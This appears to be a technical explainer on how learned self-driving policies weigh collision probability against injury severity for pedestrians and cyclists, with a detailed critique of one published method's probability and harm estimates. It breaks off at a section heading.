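# Weighing collision probability against injury severity for pedestrians and cyclists in learned driving policies

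## Why a driving policy needs a number for danger to others

In research on automated driving, an ethical cost is a number that measures how much danger a planned manoeuvre creates for people on the road. Engineers use it when they train a self-driving car's software by trial and error. Training rewards the software for making progress and separately counts the danger it causes as a cost. One family of methods multiplies the chance of a collision by the severity of the injury that would follow, then combines the results for everyone nearby. The number matters most to vulnerable road users, chiefly pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them for protection.

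The number has to capture the danger to others in common situations, such as when a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with one lane in each direction and oncoming traffic fills the other lane. The car can overtake, wait or brake. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used a recorded scene of this kind to test a policy trained with an ethical cost.

If a car overtakes a cyclist, it must either pass close or cross the centre line. A close pass endangers the cyclist, who may swerve round a pothole without warning. Crossing the line exposes the car's occupants and oncoming drivers to a head-on crash. If the car waits behind the cyclist, the cyclist and the occupants are both fairly safe, though the cyclist now has a heavy vehicle a few metres behind, and a driver further back may lose patience and try to pass them both. Hard braking quickly opens a gap to the cyclist, but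 the driver behind may run into the car, so most of the danger moves to that driver and the car's occupants.

Waiting is usually the right choice, but it takes time, and on a wide, empty road most people would expect the car to go past. The software therefore needs a way to tell when to wait and when to go past.

### Policy, reward, cost and risk

Engineers call the automated vehicle under discussion the ego vehicle. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In Li and Okhrin's system, the observations include the relative positions and speeds of up to eight nearby vehicles and up to four nearby pedestrians or cyclists. The policy outputs a target speed, a target position across the road and a short time in which to reach them.

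In reinforcement learning, the software learns its driving policy by driving through many simulated scenes and receiving a number, the reward, for each action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. Li and Okhrin's reward has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, a bonus for arriving, and penalties for leaving the road or hitting something.

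Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, which makes it hard for a policy to learn caution from a collision penalty alone. In principle it could, because every increase in the chance of a crash lowers the expected reward. But a car that passes very close to a cyclist without hitting anyone loses no reward, and gains some for keeping up its speed. Li and Okhrin saw roughly this behaviour in the cyclist scene, where a policy trained on the reward alone tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, even though its reward included a penalty for hitting cyclists.

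A cost is a second number that scores danger at each step, whether or not a collision follows. The costs at issue here start from risk, which Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define as the product of two estimates:

risk = collision probability × harm

Collision probability is the estimated chance that a planned path leads to contact with a given road user, and it depends on a forecast of where that person will go. Harm is the estimated severity of injury if contact occurs, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). It depends mainly on speeds, masses and whether a vehicle body protects the person.

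Suppose, using invented figures, that squeezing past the cyclist carries a 0.2 percent chance of contact, with a harm of 0.5. The cyclist's risk is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. Suppose also that braking hard carries a 2 percent chance that the driver behind runs into the car, with a harm of 0.05 to each side. The risk to that driver is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and the risk to the car's occupants is the same. Each party therefore faces the same risk, although the cyclist's injury would be less likely and more serious. Oncoming traffic aside, braking has the higher total risk, 0.002 against 0.001, because it endangers two parties. A planner that only minimised total risk would squeeze past the cyclist, which is why methods that use risk seldom just add it up.

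### The freezing robot problem

On a busy street, every path may carry some risk of hurting someone, so forbidding all risk is not a practical way for a designer to avoid such comparisons. The software can only forecast a spread of positions for a cyclist two seconds ahead, with most of the probability near the most likely position and a little far away from it. When some of that spread lies across every path forward, a planner that allows no risk rejects them all and the car stays where it is.

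Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described it for a mobile robot in a dense crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They also argued that better forecasts of each individual would do little to solve the problem, because it comes from forecasting people separately from the robot, as though nobody would make room for it.

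Modelling how people make room also helps a car, but some risk remains. A driver who counts on a cyclist to hold a steady line accepts a small chance that the cyclist will not. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp conclude that driving inevitably carries some residual risk of collision, so they set a maximum acceptable risk. Their planner may choose a path above that threshold only when it can find none below it, so the threshold does not leave the car stuck. In their cyclist example, overtaking exceeds the threshold, so the car takes the valid alternative of staying behind.

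A driving policy cannot avoid endangering others just by stopping, because a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard to whoever comes up behind it. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue more generally in *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple rule such as hitting the brakes does not resolve the ethical questions.

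Road authorities already make trades of this kind when they set urban speed limits, which, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, implicitly weigh acceptable risk against the flow of traffic. A learned policy with no explicit number for danger to others still trades their safety against its own progress. The terms of that trade are a by-product of the reward weights and whatever happened in training, so they are hard for anyone outside the development team to find or dispute.

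### From unavoidable crashes to everyday risk

Much of the early debate about the ethics of self-driving cars concerned a situation rarer than overtaking a cyclist, in which the car cannot stop in time and its software must choose whom to hit. The debate borrowed this situation from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one.

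Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) address such dilemmas in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* with a theory in which every road user has a moral claim on the vehicle's behaviour, and some claims are stronger than others. A pedestrian's claim to safety may outweigh a passenger's if the pedestrian would suffer the worse injury. They plan for such cases because even the most optimistic long-term estimates they cite have automation removing about 90 percent of traffic accidents, so some people will still get hurt.

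According to *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), the philosopher Davnall argues that the car has no real choice to make in these dilemmas, because the way tyres grip makes braking in a straight line always less risky than swerving. The paper responds that this fails when the people in danger are at different distances from the car, since the shortest stopping distance may then not give the best result. It also cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that a purely physical answer does not meet the need for an ethical decision.

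Critics of the trolley problem mainly object that it is a poor model of driving. Its victims are certain to die and it has only two options, whereas a real car has only probabilities to go on and can choose among a continuous range of paths. Some versions also leave out how the situation arose, which may matter for deciding who should bear the danger. The engineer and ethicist Noah Goodall was among the earlier critics to object that traffic is risky and not deterministic. He had already argued in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014) that driving always carries some risk, and that automated vehicles would probably come to decide how much risk to allow for themselves and others.

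Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car travelling between a cyclist and a truck. If the car moves away from the truck, its occupants become safer but the cyclist, who would be injured far more severely in a collision, becomes less safe. If it moves towards the truck, more of the risk falls on the occupants, because the truck is much heavier than the car. Even when no crash is imminent, the car's position in the lane determines who bears the risk. They point out that Google described in a 2014 patent how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk.

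They infer that minimising the risk to occupants generally increases the risk to vulnerable road users. This is clearest where the space is fixed, as it is between the cyclist and the truck. Slowing down can make both sides safer, but the trip then takes longer. There is a precedent for regulating the transfer of risk. The European Union banned bull bars on the fronts of vehicles after studies found that they increased the danger to vulnerable road users. A tendency to drive slightly nearer to cyclists is harder for an inspector to see than a bull bar.

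In this approach, a dilemma is the extreme case in which every available path has a high probability of hurting someone. The policy handles it with the same calculation it uses in ordinary driving.

A designer could also use a strict order of rules, such as avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects last. Rules are easy to program and explain. Geisslinger and colleagues object that such rules ignore probabilities, so a car might do something dangerous merely to comply, and that designers must write a rule in advance for each unusual situation. A risk calculation handles unusual situations without special rules, provided its estimates are good.

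They also claim that using risk would let investigators examine the car's calculations after an accident and see why it acted as it did. This is true of a planner that computes the risk of each candidate path while driving. It is only partly true of a learned policy like Li and Okhrin's, where the cost shapes the policy during training and the trained network then chooses manoeuvres without showing how their risks compare. An investigator could recompute the risk of what the car did, but that would not show why the network chose it.

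### Deaths and injuries among pedestrians and cyclists

*Pedestrians* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that 7,080 pedestrians were killed in 2024, 18 percent of all road deaths, and an estimated 71,635 were injured. NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026) reports 1,103 deaths and an estimated 52,887 injuries for the same year, including riders of motorised bicycles. Together the two groups made up about a fifth of the 39,254 people killed on American roads that year. Nearly all American road deaths so far have been in crashes with human drivers.

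Pedestrian deaths have fallen every year since 2022, but injuries have not. NHTSA estimates that the number of injured pedestrians rose 5 percent in 2024, and its cyclist fact sheet reports a 6 percent rise in injured cyclists. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025 in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026). That is 7 percent fewer than in 2024 but still 5 percent more than before the pandemic. The projection uses preliminary state data and starts from a higher 2024 figure than the federal count, so the two series should not be mixed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects a similar decline of 6.7 percent in all road deaths, which suggests that walking has not become much safer relative to other ways of travelling.

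A measure of danger also needs a term for severity, because a policy trained only to have fewer collisions would treat a scraped bumper and a struck pedestrian as equal. The federal figures for 2024 show how much severity differs among road users. One pedestrian died for about every 10 injured, compared with one death for about every 62 injuries among all road users. For cyclists the ratio was one to 48, much nearer the average. These ratios are rough, because the injury counts are estimates and may miss more slight injuries in some groups than in others.

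Sixty percent of the cyclists killed and 73 percent of the pedestrians killed were away from intersections, where safety often depends mainly on a car's speed and the room it leaves. Three-quarters of the pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, and a risk calculation can protect only people the car's sensors have detected.

Anyone who proposes to train cars on an ethical cost must therefore answer three questions. How do engineers turn a forecast of one cyclist's path into a single number for the danger to everyone nearby? Who decides how to weigh one person's danger against another's, or a fair spread of danger against a low total? And do cars trained this way hurt fewer people, or do they only score better on the measure used to train them?

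## Estimating how likely a collision is

To turn a forecast of a cyclist's path into a risk, the software must first estimate the chance that the car and the cyclist will collide. It does this by comparing the forecast with the car's planned path. These calculations usually treat the planned path as exact, but the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches.

### Forecasting where people will be

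Such a forecast often consists of a mean path with a Gaussian spread. The mean path gives the cyclist's expected position at a series of moments, for instance every tenth of a second over the next two seconds. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to two dimensions, is centered on each position. Its covariance matrix, a small table of numbers, describes the spread along and across the road and whether errors in the two directions tend to go together.

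Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network to produce forecasts in this form. Li and Okhrin do the same for vehicles, using a network that combines the recent movements of nearby traffic with a bird's-eye image of the road.

A single bell curve poorly represents a choice between two routes. If a cyclist nearing a junction may ride straight on or turn left, the curve's mean lies between the two routes, where the cyclist is unlikely to go. The method in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) avoids this problem by accepting a forecast of any shape, including one with separate clusters for very different behaviours.

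### From overlap to probability

That paper defines two road users as colliding if the areas they occupy on the ground, called footprints, intersect. Researchers usually simplify footprints to rectangles. Speed affects the probability of a collision only by changing where the footprints will be, but it also affects the harm a collision causes.

The collision probability at a given moment is the share of the forecast in which the footprints of the car and the cyclist overlap. It equals the integral of the Gaussian forecast over all cyclist positions that would put any part of the cyclist inside the car's rectangle.

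This is easy to do by hand when the car is level with the cyclist. Take a car 1.8 m wide and a cyclist 0.6 m wide. They overlap whenever their centres are less than 1.2 m apart, which is half their combined width. Suppose the forecast puts the centres 1.3 m apart, leaving a gap of 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m across the road. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the chance of overlap is

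Φ((1.2 − 1.3) / 0.5) − Φ((−1.2 − 1.3) / 0.5) = Φ(−0.2) − Φ(−5) ≈ 0.42

The probability is 0.42 even though the plan misses the cyclist, because the 10 cm gap is small compared with the half-metre spread. Strictly, 0.42 is the chance that the two bodies overlap across the road. Their combined length is several metres, so moderate errors along the road hardly change this figure.

The integral has no simple formula in general, because vehicles turn and errors in the two directions can be correlated. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues, 2024) replaces the footprints with sets of circles, which are easier to handle because whether two circles overlap depends only on the distance between their centres. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic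 Scenarios* (Wei and Wang, 2024) adds the collision probabilities calculated at a vehicle's centre, front and rear. Such a sum can count the same collision more than once, and can even exceed 1, unless the probabilities are scaled down first.

The software can also use Monte Carlo sampling, drawing many possible positions from the forecast and counting how many produce an overlap. According to *Fast and Accurate Collision Probability Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a naive version is orders of magnitude slower than the best methods. The paper describes an improved version that takes milliseconds and stays within 5 percent of the true value.

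Li and Okhrin trained each policy for 1.5 million steps. If each step required estimating the collision probability for twelve nearby road users at twenty moments in the plan, training one policy would require 360 million estimates. At one millisecond each, they would take 100 hours of computing.

### A faster method and its blind spot

Li and Okhrin save time by splitting the calculation into two stages. They first place boxes around the car and the other road user, both on their mean paths, and test whether the boxes overlap. The test uses the separating axis theorem, by which two convex shapes are apart if their projections onto some line do not overlap. For two rectangles, only lines perpendicular to their sides need to be checked. If the boxes are apart, the collision probability for that moment is 0 and the calculation stops.

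If the boxes overlap, the software computes the Mahalanobis distance, D, between the car's planned position and the other person's mean position. This is a distance measured in units of the forecast's own spread, so a metre counts for more in a direction where the forecast is precise. Written out,

D² = (p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ)

where p is the car's position, μ the person's mean position and Σ the covariance matrix. When the car and the cyclist are level and errors in the two directions are unrelated, D is just the sideways offset divided by the sideways standard deviation. Li and Okhrin convert D into a probability with the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which simplifies to exp(−D²/2).

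For the pass with a 10 cm gap, the boxes on the mean paths do not overlap, so the method gives 0, but the integral gives 0.42. If the car moves 20 cm closer, to an offset of 1.1 m, the boxes overlap by 10 cm. Then D = 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2, and the method gives exp(−2.42), or about 0.09, while the integral gives 0.58. The table compares the two at other offsets.

| Distance between centres | Gap on the mean paths | Two-stage method | Gaussian chance of overlap |
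|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | overlap of 0.6 m | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 1.1 m | overlap of 0.1 m | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1.7 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2.2 m | 1.0 m | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2.7 m | 1.5 m | 0 | 0.001 |

These figures follow from the equations in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. A retitled version of the paper, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), still builds the cost from collision probability and harm. Li and Okhrin's released code may differ from the equations in some details.

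These equations assign zero collision probability both to a pass that leaves 10 cm and to one that leaves 1.5 m, so this part of the cost gives the policy no reason to prefer the wider pass. This is a serious fault in a measure meant to protect cyclists. Li and Okhrin's policy did stay behind the cyclist in their recorded scene, but if the mean paths never crossed, something else must explain why it did, possibly the oncoming traffic.

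The method also scores glancing contact too low. The squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution when the point is drawn at random from the forecast, but the car's planned position is not. For a given D, exp(−D²/2) is the chance that the cyclist ends up further from the mean position, in Mahalanobis distance, than the car's centre is. Once the boxes overlap, the car's width and length do not affect this value, although a collision only needs the edges to meet.

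This error can be larger along the road than across it. A car 4.5 m long touches a bicycle 1.8 m long from behind when their centres are 3.15 m apart. Suppose a plan has the car brake late and overlap the bicycle by 10 cm, and the forecast has a spread of 1 m along the road. The two-stage method gives a collision probability of about 1 percent, while the integral gives 54 percent.

Li and Okhrin justify their method on the grounds that it takes less computation than Monte Carlo sampling. But sampling isn't the only alternative, since the integral takes only a few evaluations of Φ when a car is travelling parallel to a cyclist and the errors in the two directions are unrelated. A fix that adds little computation would be to enlarge the boxes before testing them, so that the method skips only people who are clearly out of reach, and then to integrate over the true footprints.

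### One number for a whole path

A planned path covers many moments, and the collision probability and the harm both change along it. Geisslinger and colleagues multiply the two at each moment and use the highest result as the path's risk for a given road user. Li and Okhrin also take the maximum, as do Wei and Wang.

The reason is that successive moments are not independent. Suppose the chance of overlap is 5 percent at each of twenty moments during a pass. If every moment were a fresh roll of the dice, the chance of at least one collision would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. But a cyclist who is 30 cm closer to the car than forecast will still be about 30 cm closer a tenth of a second later. Much the same set of unlucky futures leads to contact at every moment, so the true figure may be only a little above 5 percent. (Curiously, Li and Okhrin state that they assume collisions at different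 moments are independent, which would call for the 64 percent.)

The maximum is a lower bound on the chance of a collision at some point during the plan, which can be a good deal higher. A cyclist has more opportunities to swerve into a car that stays alongside for two seconds than into one that stays for half a second, but both passes get the same score if their highest momentary probabilities are equal. Training still reflects some of this difference because the car keeps making new plans and the penalties for all of them are added up. A longer pass therefore gets a larger total penalty, although this total counts the same danger many times and is no longer a probability.

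Li and Okhrin's design may also have a loophole. The policy chooses how long each plan lasts, up to two seconds, and the recorded risk is the maximum over only that period. Shortening a plan can therefore lower its recorded risk but not raise it. However, the reward favors longer plans because it adds up speed and progress over the plan's length, and danger that a short plan leaves out may still appear in the next one.

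Other researchers estimate the probability over the whole period directly. In *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017) ask how likely a collision is within the next three seconds. They calculate this using a collision rate, the chance per second that the two road users come into contact. Because the rate covers only the moment when contact begins, a long overlap is not counted again at every time step.

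*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) addresses a similar problem for a car overtaking another vehicle whose movement is uncertain. It uses a Poisson process, a standard model for events that occur at random, with a rate that changes over time. The chance of at least one event is then 1 − exp(−A), where A is the rate added up over the period. Longer exposure raises A, so the result depends on how long the danger lasts as well as on its peak.

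### True futures in place of forecasts

Li and Okhrin used their neural network to forecast vehicles only. For pedestrians and cyclists, they took each person's actual future path from the recording and added Gaussian noise to represent uncertainty. Their published settings do not include the size of the noise.

The policy can be trained with true futures because it never receives the forecasts. It drives using what it observes and its memory of the last few moments. True futures let training score each plan by where people actually went. The penalty is high when the plan really was heading for somebody, so the policy has to learn which early signs come before that. An inaccurate forecast would make the scores less accurate.

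Estimating risk from the path a person actually took leaves out dangers that did not materialise. If a cyclist could have swerved round a pothole but rode over it, the true path is straight, and only the added noise represents the possible swerve. In the box test, the boxes then overlap only if the plan would actually have hit the person, or if the noise happens to push the mean path into the car's way. If the noise is small, the cost term for pedestrians and cyclists is close to a second collision penalty applied up to two seconds early.

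The recorded paths also stay the same whatever the car does, whereas a real cyclist might move over or brake when a car comes up close behind. Since Li and Okhrin calculate the risks they report in the same way as the risks they train on, their results do not show how the approach would perform with a forecaster that makes mistakes about pedestrians or cyclists. They name forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists as a next step.

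### When the forecast is too sure of itself

A forecast is well calibrated if its predicted spread matches its actual errors. The proper use of exp(−D²/2) is as a simple check of this for a two-dimensional Gaussian, where it gives the fraction of people who should be more than a Mahalanobis distance D from their predicted mean position. About 39 percent should be within a distance of 1, and about 86 percent within a distance of 2. If the predicted spread is half the true spread in every direction, only 39 percent will be inside the region that should hold 86 percent.

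Researchers often judge forecasters by measures other than calibration. Wei and Wang, for example, report the average distance between the forecast path and the real one, and the distance at the final moment. Both measures depend on the mean path and not on the forecast spread, so a forecaster could do well on them and still be badly over-confident. Li and Okhrin do not report a calibration check for the vehicle forecasts they use. A useful check would separate pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, because a forecaster that is under-confident about cars and over-confident about cyclists could appear well calibrated on average.

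Over-confidence matters most for passes that look safe, because it understates their collision probability by a larger factor. If the same car and cyclist are half a metre apart and the predicted spread is 0.25 m when the true spread is 0.5 m, the integral gives a collision probability of 2.3 percent instead of 16 percent, about seven times too low. With a gap of one metre, it gives 0.003 percent instead of 2.3 percent, about 700 times too low.

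The two-stage method, by contrast, gives 0 for both of these passes whatever the spread. At an offset of 1.1 m, where the mean path is already a collision, halving the predicted spread cuts its estimate from 0.09 to 0.00006, while the integral rises from 0.58 to 0.66. The two-stage estimate therefore falls as the forecast becomes more certain that the car will clip the cyclist.

A model can also get the average spread right and still underestimate the chance of a collision. Suppose a cyclist rides with a spread of 0.25 m on 99 passes out of 100 and swerves just over a metre towards the car on the other one. The overall standard deviation is then about 0.27 m. A Gaussian with that spread has thin tails, so it gives too little probability to the sudden swerve. It puts the chance of contact across a one-metre gap at roughly 1 in 10,000, when the real chance is slightly more than 1 in 100.

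These errors carry directly into the risk estimate, and so into the cost function. If contact would cause a harm of 0.5, the cyclist's risk in the one-metre pass should be about 0.011, but the over-confident forecast makes it 0.000016. Training then barely penalises the pass, so the policy has little incentive to give up the speed and progress it brings. If forecasts are sound for vehicles but too narrow for cyclists, the policy will tend to shift risk towards cyclists, even when the designer has given everyone equal weight. Doubling or tripling the weight on cyclists would do little to correct a 700-fold error.

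## Estimating how badly a person would be hurt

To turn a collision probability into a risk, the software also needs an estimate of harm. Li and Okhrin use a method from Geisslinger and colleagues, which first calculates how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed, then converts that change into a harm value.

The estimate has to be crude, because a planner repeats it for a great many possible collisions and has little information about the people the car might hit. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that a car cannot determine how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment they have. He therefore uses only the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle body surrounds the person.

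### The change in speed

When road users A and B collide, the model gives the change in A's speed as

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. If B is a car and A is a pedestrian standing still, it equals the car's speed. The fraction divides this speed between the two parties, with the larger share going to the lighter one.

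The formula follows from the conservation of momentum if the two parties move at the same speed after impact. With a 1,500 kg car and a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's share of the closing speed is 1,500/1,575, or 95 percent. A car travelling at 50 km/h therefore changes the pedestrian's speed by about 48 km/h and its own by about 2 km/h.

The collision angle affects relative speed more for cyclists than for pedestrians, because cyclists move faster. If a car at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, the relative speed is 30 km/h from behind, 54 km/h at a right angle and 70 km/h head-on.

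### From speed change to serious injury

The second step is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 towards 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c0 − c1 Δv − c_area))

Here c0 sets how low the curve starts, c1 sets how steeply it rises, and c_area shifts it according to which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated these coefficients from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes.

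To fit such a curve, they needed a yes-or-no outcome. They chose whether a person had an injury of grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Grade 3 means serious, and a broken thigh bone typically qualifies. Researchers write this outcome as MAIS3+, because a person's MAIS, or Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, is the grade of their worst injury.

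H is the estimated chance that a collision would seriously injure the person. Multiplying H by the collision probability gives the chance that the person is both hit and seriously injured.

A death and a broken thigh bone both count as MAIS3+. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. The drawback is that two manoeuvres with the same chance of serious injury get the same score, even if one is far more likely to kill.

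They also leave out property damage because they hold that personal injury must take clear priority. They exclude age, gender and quality of life to meet the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries.

Li and Okhrin give their coefficients as c0 = 4.457 and c1 = 0.177. Geisslinger plots the curve against a speed change in metres per second, and these values make sense in that unit. In kilometres per hour, they would imply a 50% chance of serious injury to a car occupant at a speed change of only 25 km/h.

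For the pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the speed change is 13.2 m/s. With c_area set to 0,

H = 1 / (1 + exp(4.457 − 0.177 × 13.2)) ≈ 0.11

At 30 km/h, the harm to the pedestrian is about 0.045. In the 50 km/h collision, the harm to the car's occupants is about 0.013. If the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the harm to the cyclist is about 0.045 in a collision from behind, 0.12 at a right angle and 0.23 head-on.

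### Harm that never reaches zero

The occupants' 0.013 is almost entirely an artefact of the curve. With c_area at 0, the curve never falls below 1 / (1 + exp(4.457)), or about 0.011, even when a person's speed does not change. Geisslinger acknowledges that harm should be zero at that point, but expects the error to be insignificant because he assumes that a speed change of zero means both parties are standing still.

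That reasoning does not account for unequal masses. When a car hits a pedestrian, the car's speed hardly changes, so its occupants are near the bottom of the curve. Their estimated risk there is mostly error, so comparing it with the real danger to the pedestrian is misleading.

The floor also compresses the differences between low speeds. A pedestrian's harm is about 0.014 at 5 km/h and 0.045 at 30 km/h, which is roughly a threefold increase. Kinetic energy, which Geisslinger cites as a robust indicator of harm, increases 36-fold. The floor matters most for the maximin principle, which uses harm without its probability, because even someone the car is very unlikely to hit has a harm of at least 0.011.

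*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (De Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem with a simpler measure, the speed change multiplied by a vulnerability factor for each type of road user. It assumes that a struck pedestrian takes on the car's full speed and that the car does not slow, so its occupants' harm is zero. This is a good approximation for a car and a pedestrian.

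Their measure is linear, so doubling the speed change doubles the estimated harm, but real injury risk rises faster than that over much of the urban speed range. They concede that the vulnerability factor depends on speed. They take it from published fatality curves, which mostly cover frontal collisions, because data that also include angle and mass are hard to find. The measure is also not a probability, so multiplying it by the chance of a collision does not give the chance of an injury. This matters less for their purpose because they use the measure only when every available action leads to a collision.

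### People without a vehicle body

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate harm curves for protected people, such as car occupants, and unprotected people, including both pedestrians and cyclists. In Geisslinger's dissertation, estimated harm is higher for unprotected people than for protected people at the same speed change. The area of impact changes the estimate only for protected people, for whom he plots separate curves for side, front and rear impacts.

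Li and Okhrin print only one set of coefficients, with c_area values of 0.244 for side impacts and −0.431 for rear impacts. These values match the pattern of the protected curves, so the set is very probably the one for vehicle occupants, not the one for pedestrians and cyclists.

If Li and Okhrin apply this set to everyone, a pedestrian's estimated harm is higher than a driver's only because the pedestrian weighs less. Suppose a car at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding ahead at 20 km/h. The cyclist's harm is 0.045. If the car instead brakes to 20 km/h and another car of the same weight hits it from behind at 50 km/h, each car's speed changes by 15 km/h and the harm to the driver behind is 0.024. The cyclist's harm is less than twice the driver's, and the model does not account for the protection the driver gets from a crumple zone, seat belt or airbag.

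Curves fitted to pedestrians alone show how much this matters. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2013) estimates the risk of an injury of grade 4 or higher from American crashes in the 1990s. *Pedestrian Fatality Risk as a Function of Car Impact Speed* (Rosén and Sander, 2009) estimates the risk of death from German crashes. The table compares both with the printed curve, interpolating between the speeds for which Tefft gives a risk.

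| Impact speed | Printed curve: grade 3 or higher | Tefft: grade 4 or higher | Rosén and Sander: death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.5% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 40 km/h | 7% | 25% | 4% |
| 50 km/h | 11% | 43% | 8% |
| 60 km/h | 16% | 65% | 18% |

The printed curve should give the highest figure in every row because it covers the widest range of injuries. But at 50 km/h its figure is about a quarter of Tefft's, and at 60 km/h its risk of serious injury is lower than the risk of death. It reaches a 50% risk of serious injury only at an impact speed of about 95 km/h, while Tefft's curve reaches a 50% risk of a grade 4 injury at about 53 km/h.

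Pedestrian curves also disagree with one another. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies in *The Relationship Between Impact Speed and the Probability of Pedestrian Fatality* and put the risk of death at 10 percent at 37 km/h and 50 percent at 59 km/h, well above the German estimate. Differences in vehicles, victims' ages and how researchers corrected for missing crashes could all contribute. Even compared with the lowest of these curves, the printed one appears too low for pedestrians.

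Compared with Tefft's estimates, the harm to pedestrians is understated nearly threefold at 30 km/h and fourfold at 50 km/h. The gap is probably larger, because Tefft leaves out grade 3 injuries. This error is fairly stable across urban speeds, unlike the error from an over-confident forecast. Multiplying the harm to pedestrians by three or four would correct much of it, but using the unprotected curve would be simpler.

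But Li and Okhrin's results raise a further doubt. They report that in one test scene, where two cars prepare to turn left across each other's path, a policy trained without the ethical cost creates a peak risk of 0.7 to others. Risk is harm multiplied by a probability, so harm must be at least 0.7. On the printed curve, with speeds in metres per second, even a head-on crash between two equally heavy cars at 80 km/h each gives a harm of only about 0.37. Their simulation does not allow the car to exceed 80 km/h.

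One possible explanation is that their code feeds kilometres per hour into a curve fitted for metres per second, which would produce values near 0.7 at ordinary junction speeds. It might instead use other coefficients or add up the risks of several people. If the units are the cause, the model overstates harm to pedestrians, giving about 0.65 at 30 km/h and 0.98 at 50 km/h. Slowing from 80 to 50 km/h would then hardly lower the estimated harm, although it would still give the car more room to stop.

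Because the code is public, other researchers can check which units and coefficients it applies to pedestrians. They can compare it with *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the code TUMFTM released for Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. That code credits a bachelor's thesis by Tobias Geissenberger for work on harm prediction.

### Vehicle shape and the fall to the ground

Even a curve fitted to pedestrians would miss differences between vehicles if it used only mass and speed. In the speed-change formula, doubling the car's mass from 1,500 to 3,000 kg raises the pedestrian's harm at 50 km/h only from 0.108 to 0.113, because the car is already so much heavier than the pedestrian.

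The shape of the vehicle's front can matter more. A low bonnet usually strikes an adult's legs, and the person rolls onto it. A tall, blunt front strikes the pelvis or chest and tends to throw the person forward onto the road. A front that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's head. Monfort and Mueller therefore model the combined effects of impact speed and front-end height in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (2024). They did this work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers.

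The omission of front height is one of the easier ones to fix in a driving policy. The vehicle that would hit the pedestrian is always the one the policy controls, and the operator knows exactly how tall its front is. An operator that fits the same software to a low saloon and a large van could give each its own injury risk curve.

The fall is harder to model. A standing adult's head can hit the ground at about 20 km/h from the fall alone. The crash records behind the harm curve include injuries from the road as well as from the vehicle. But the curve averages them over all collisions with the same speed change, so it gives the same estimate for a fall onto grass as for one into the path of a lorry.

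The averaging is especially misleading when a car clips a cyclist while overtaking. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h, the relative speed is only 10 km/h, and the printed curve gives a harm of 0.018, barely above its floor. But the cyclist may still hit the road at 20 km/h or fall under a following vehicle. The formula also assumes that the car and cyclist stick together, which they do not in a glancing contact, so it may overstate the cyclist's change in speed while understating the danger of the crash.

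### Age and injury models from driverless-car developers

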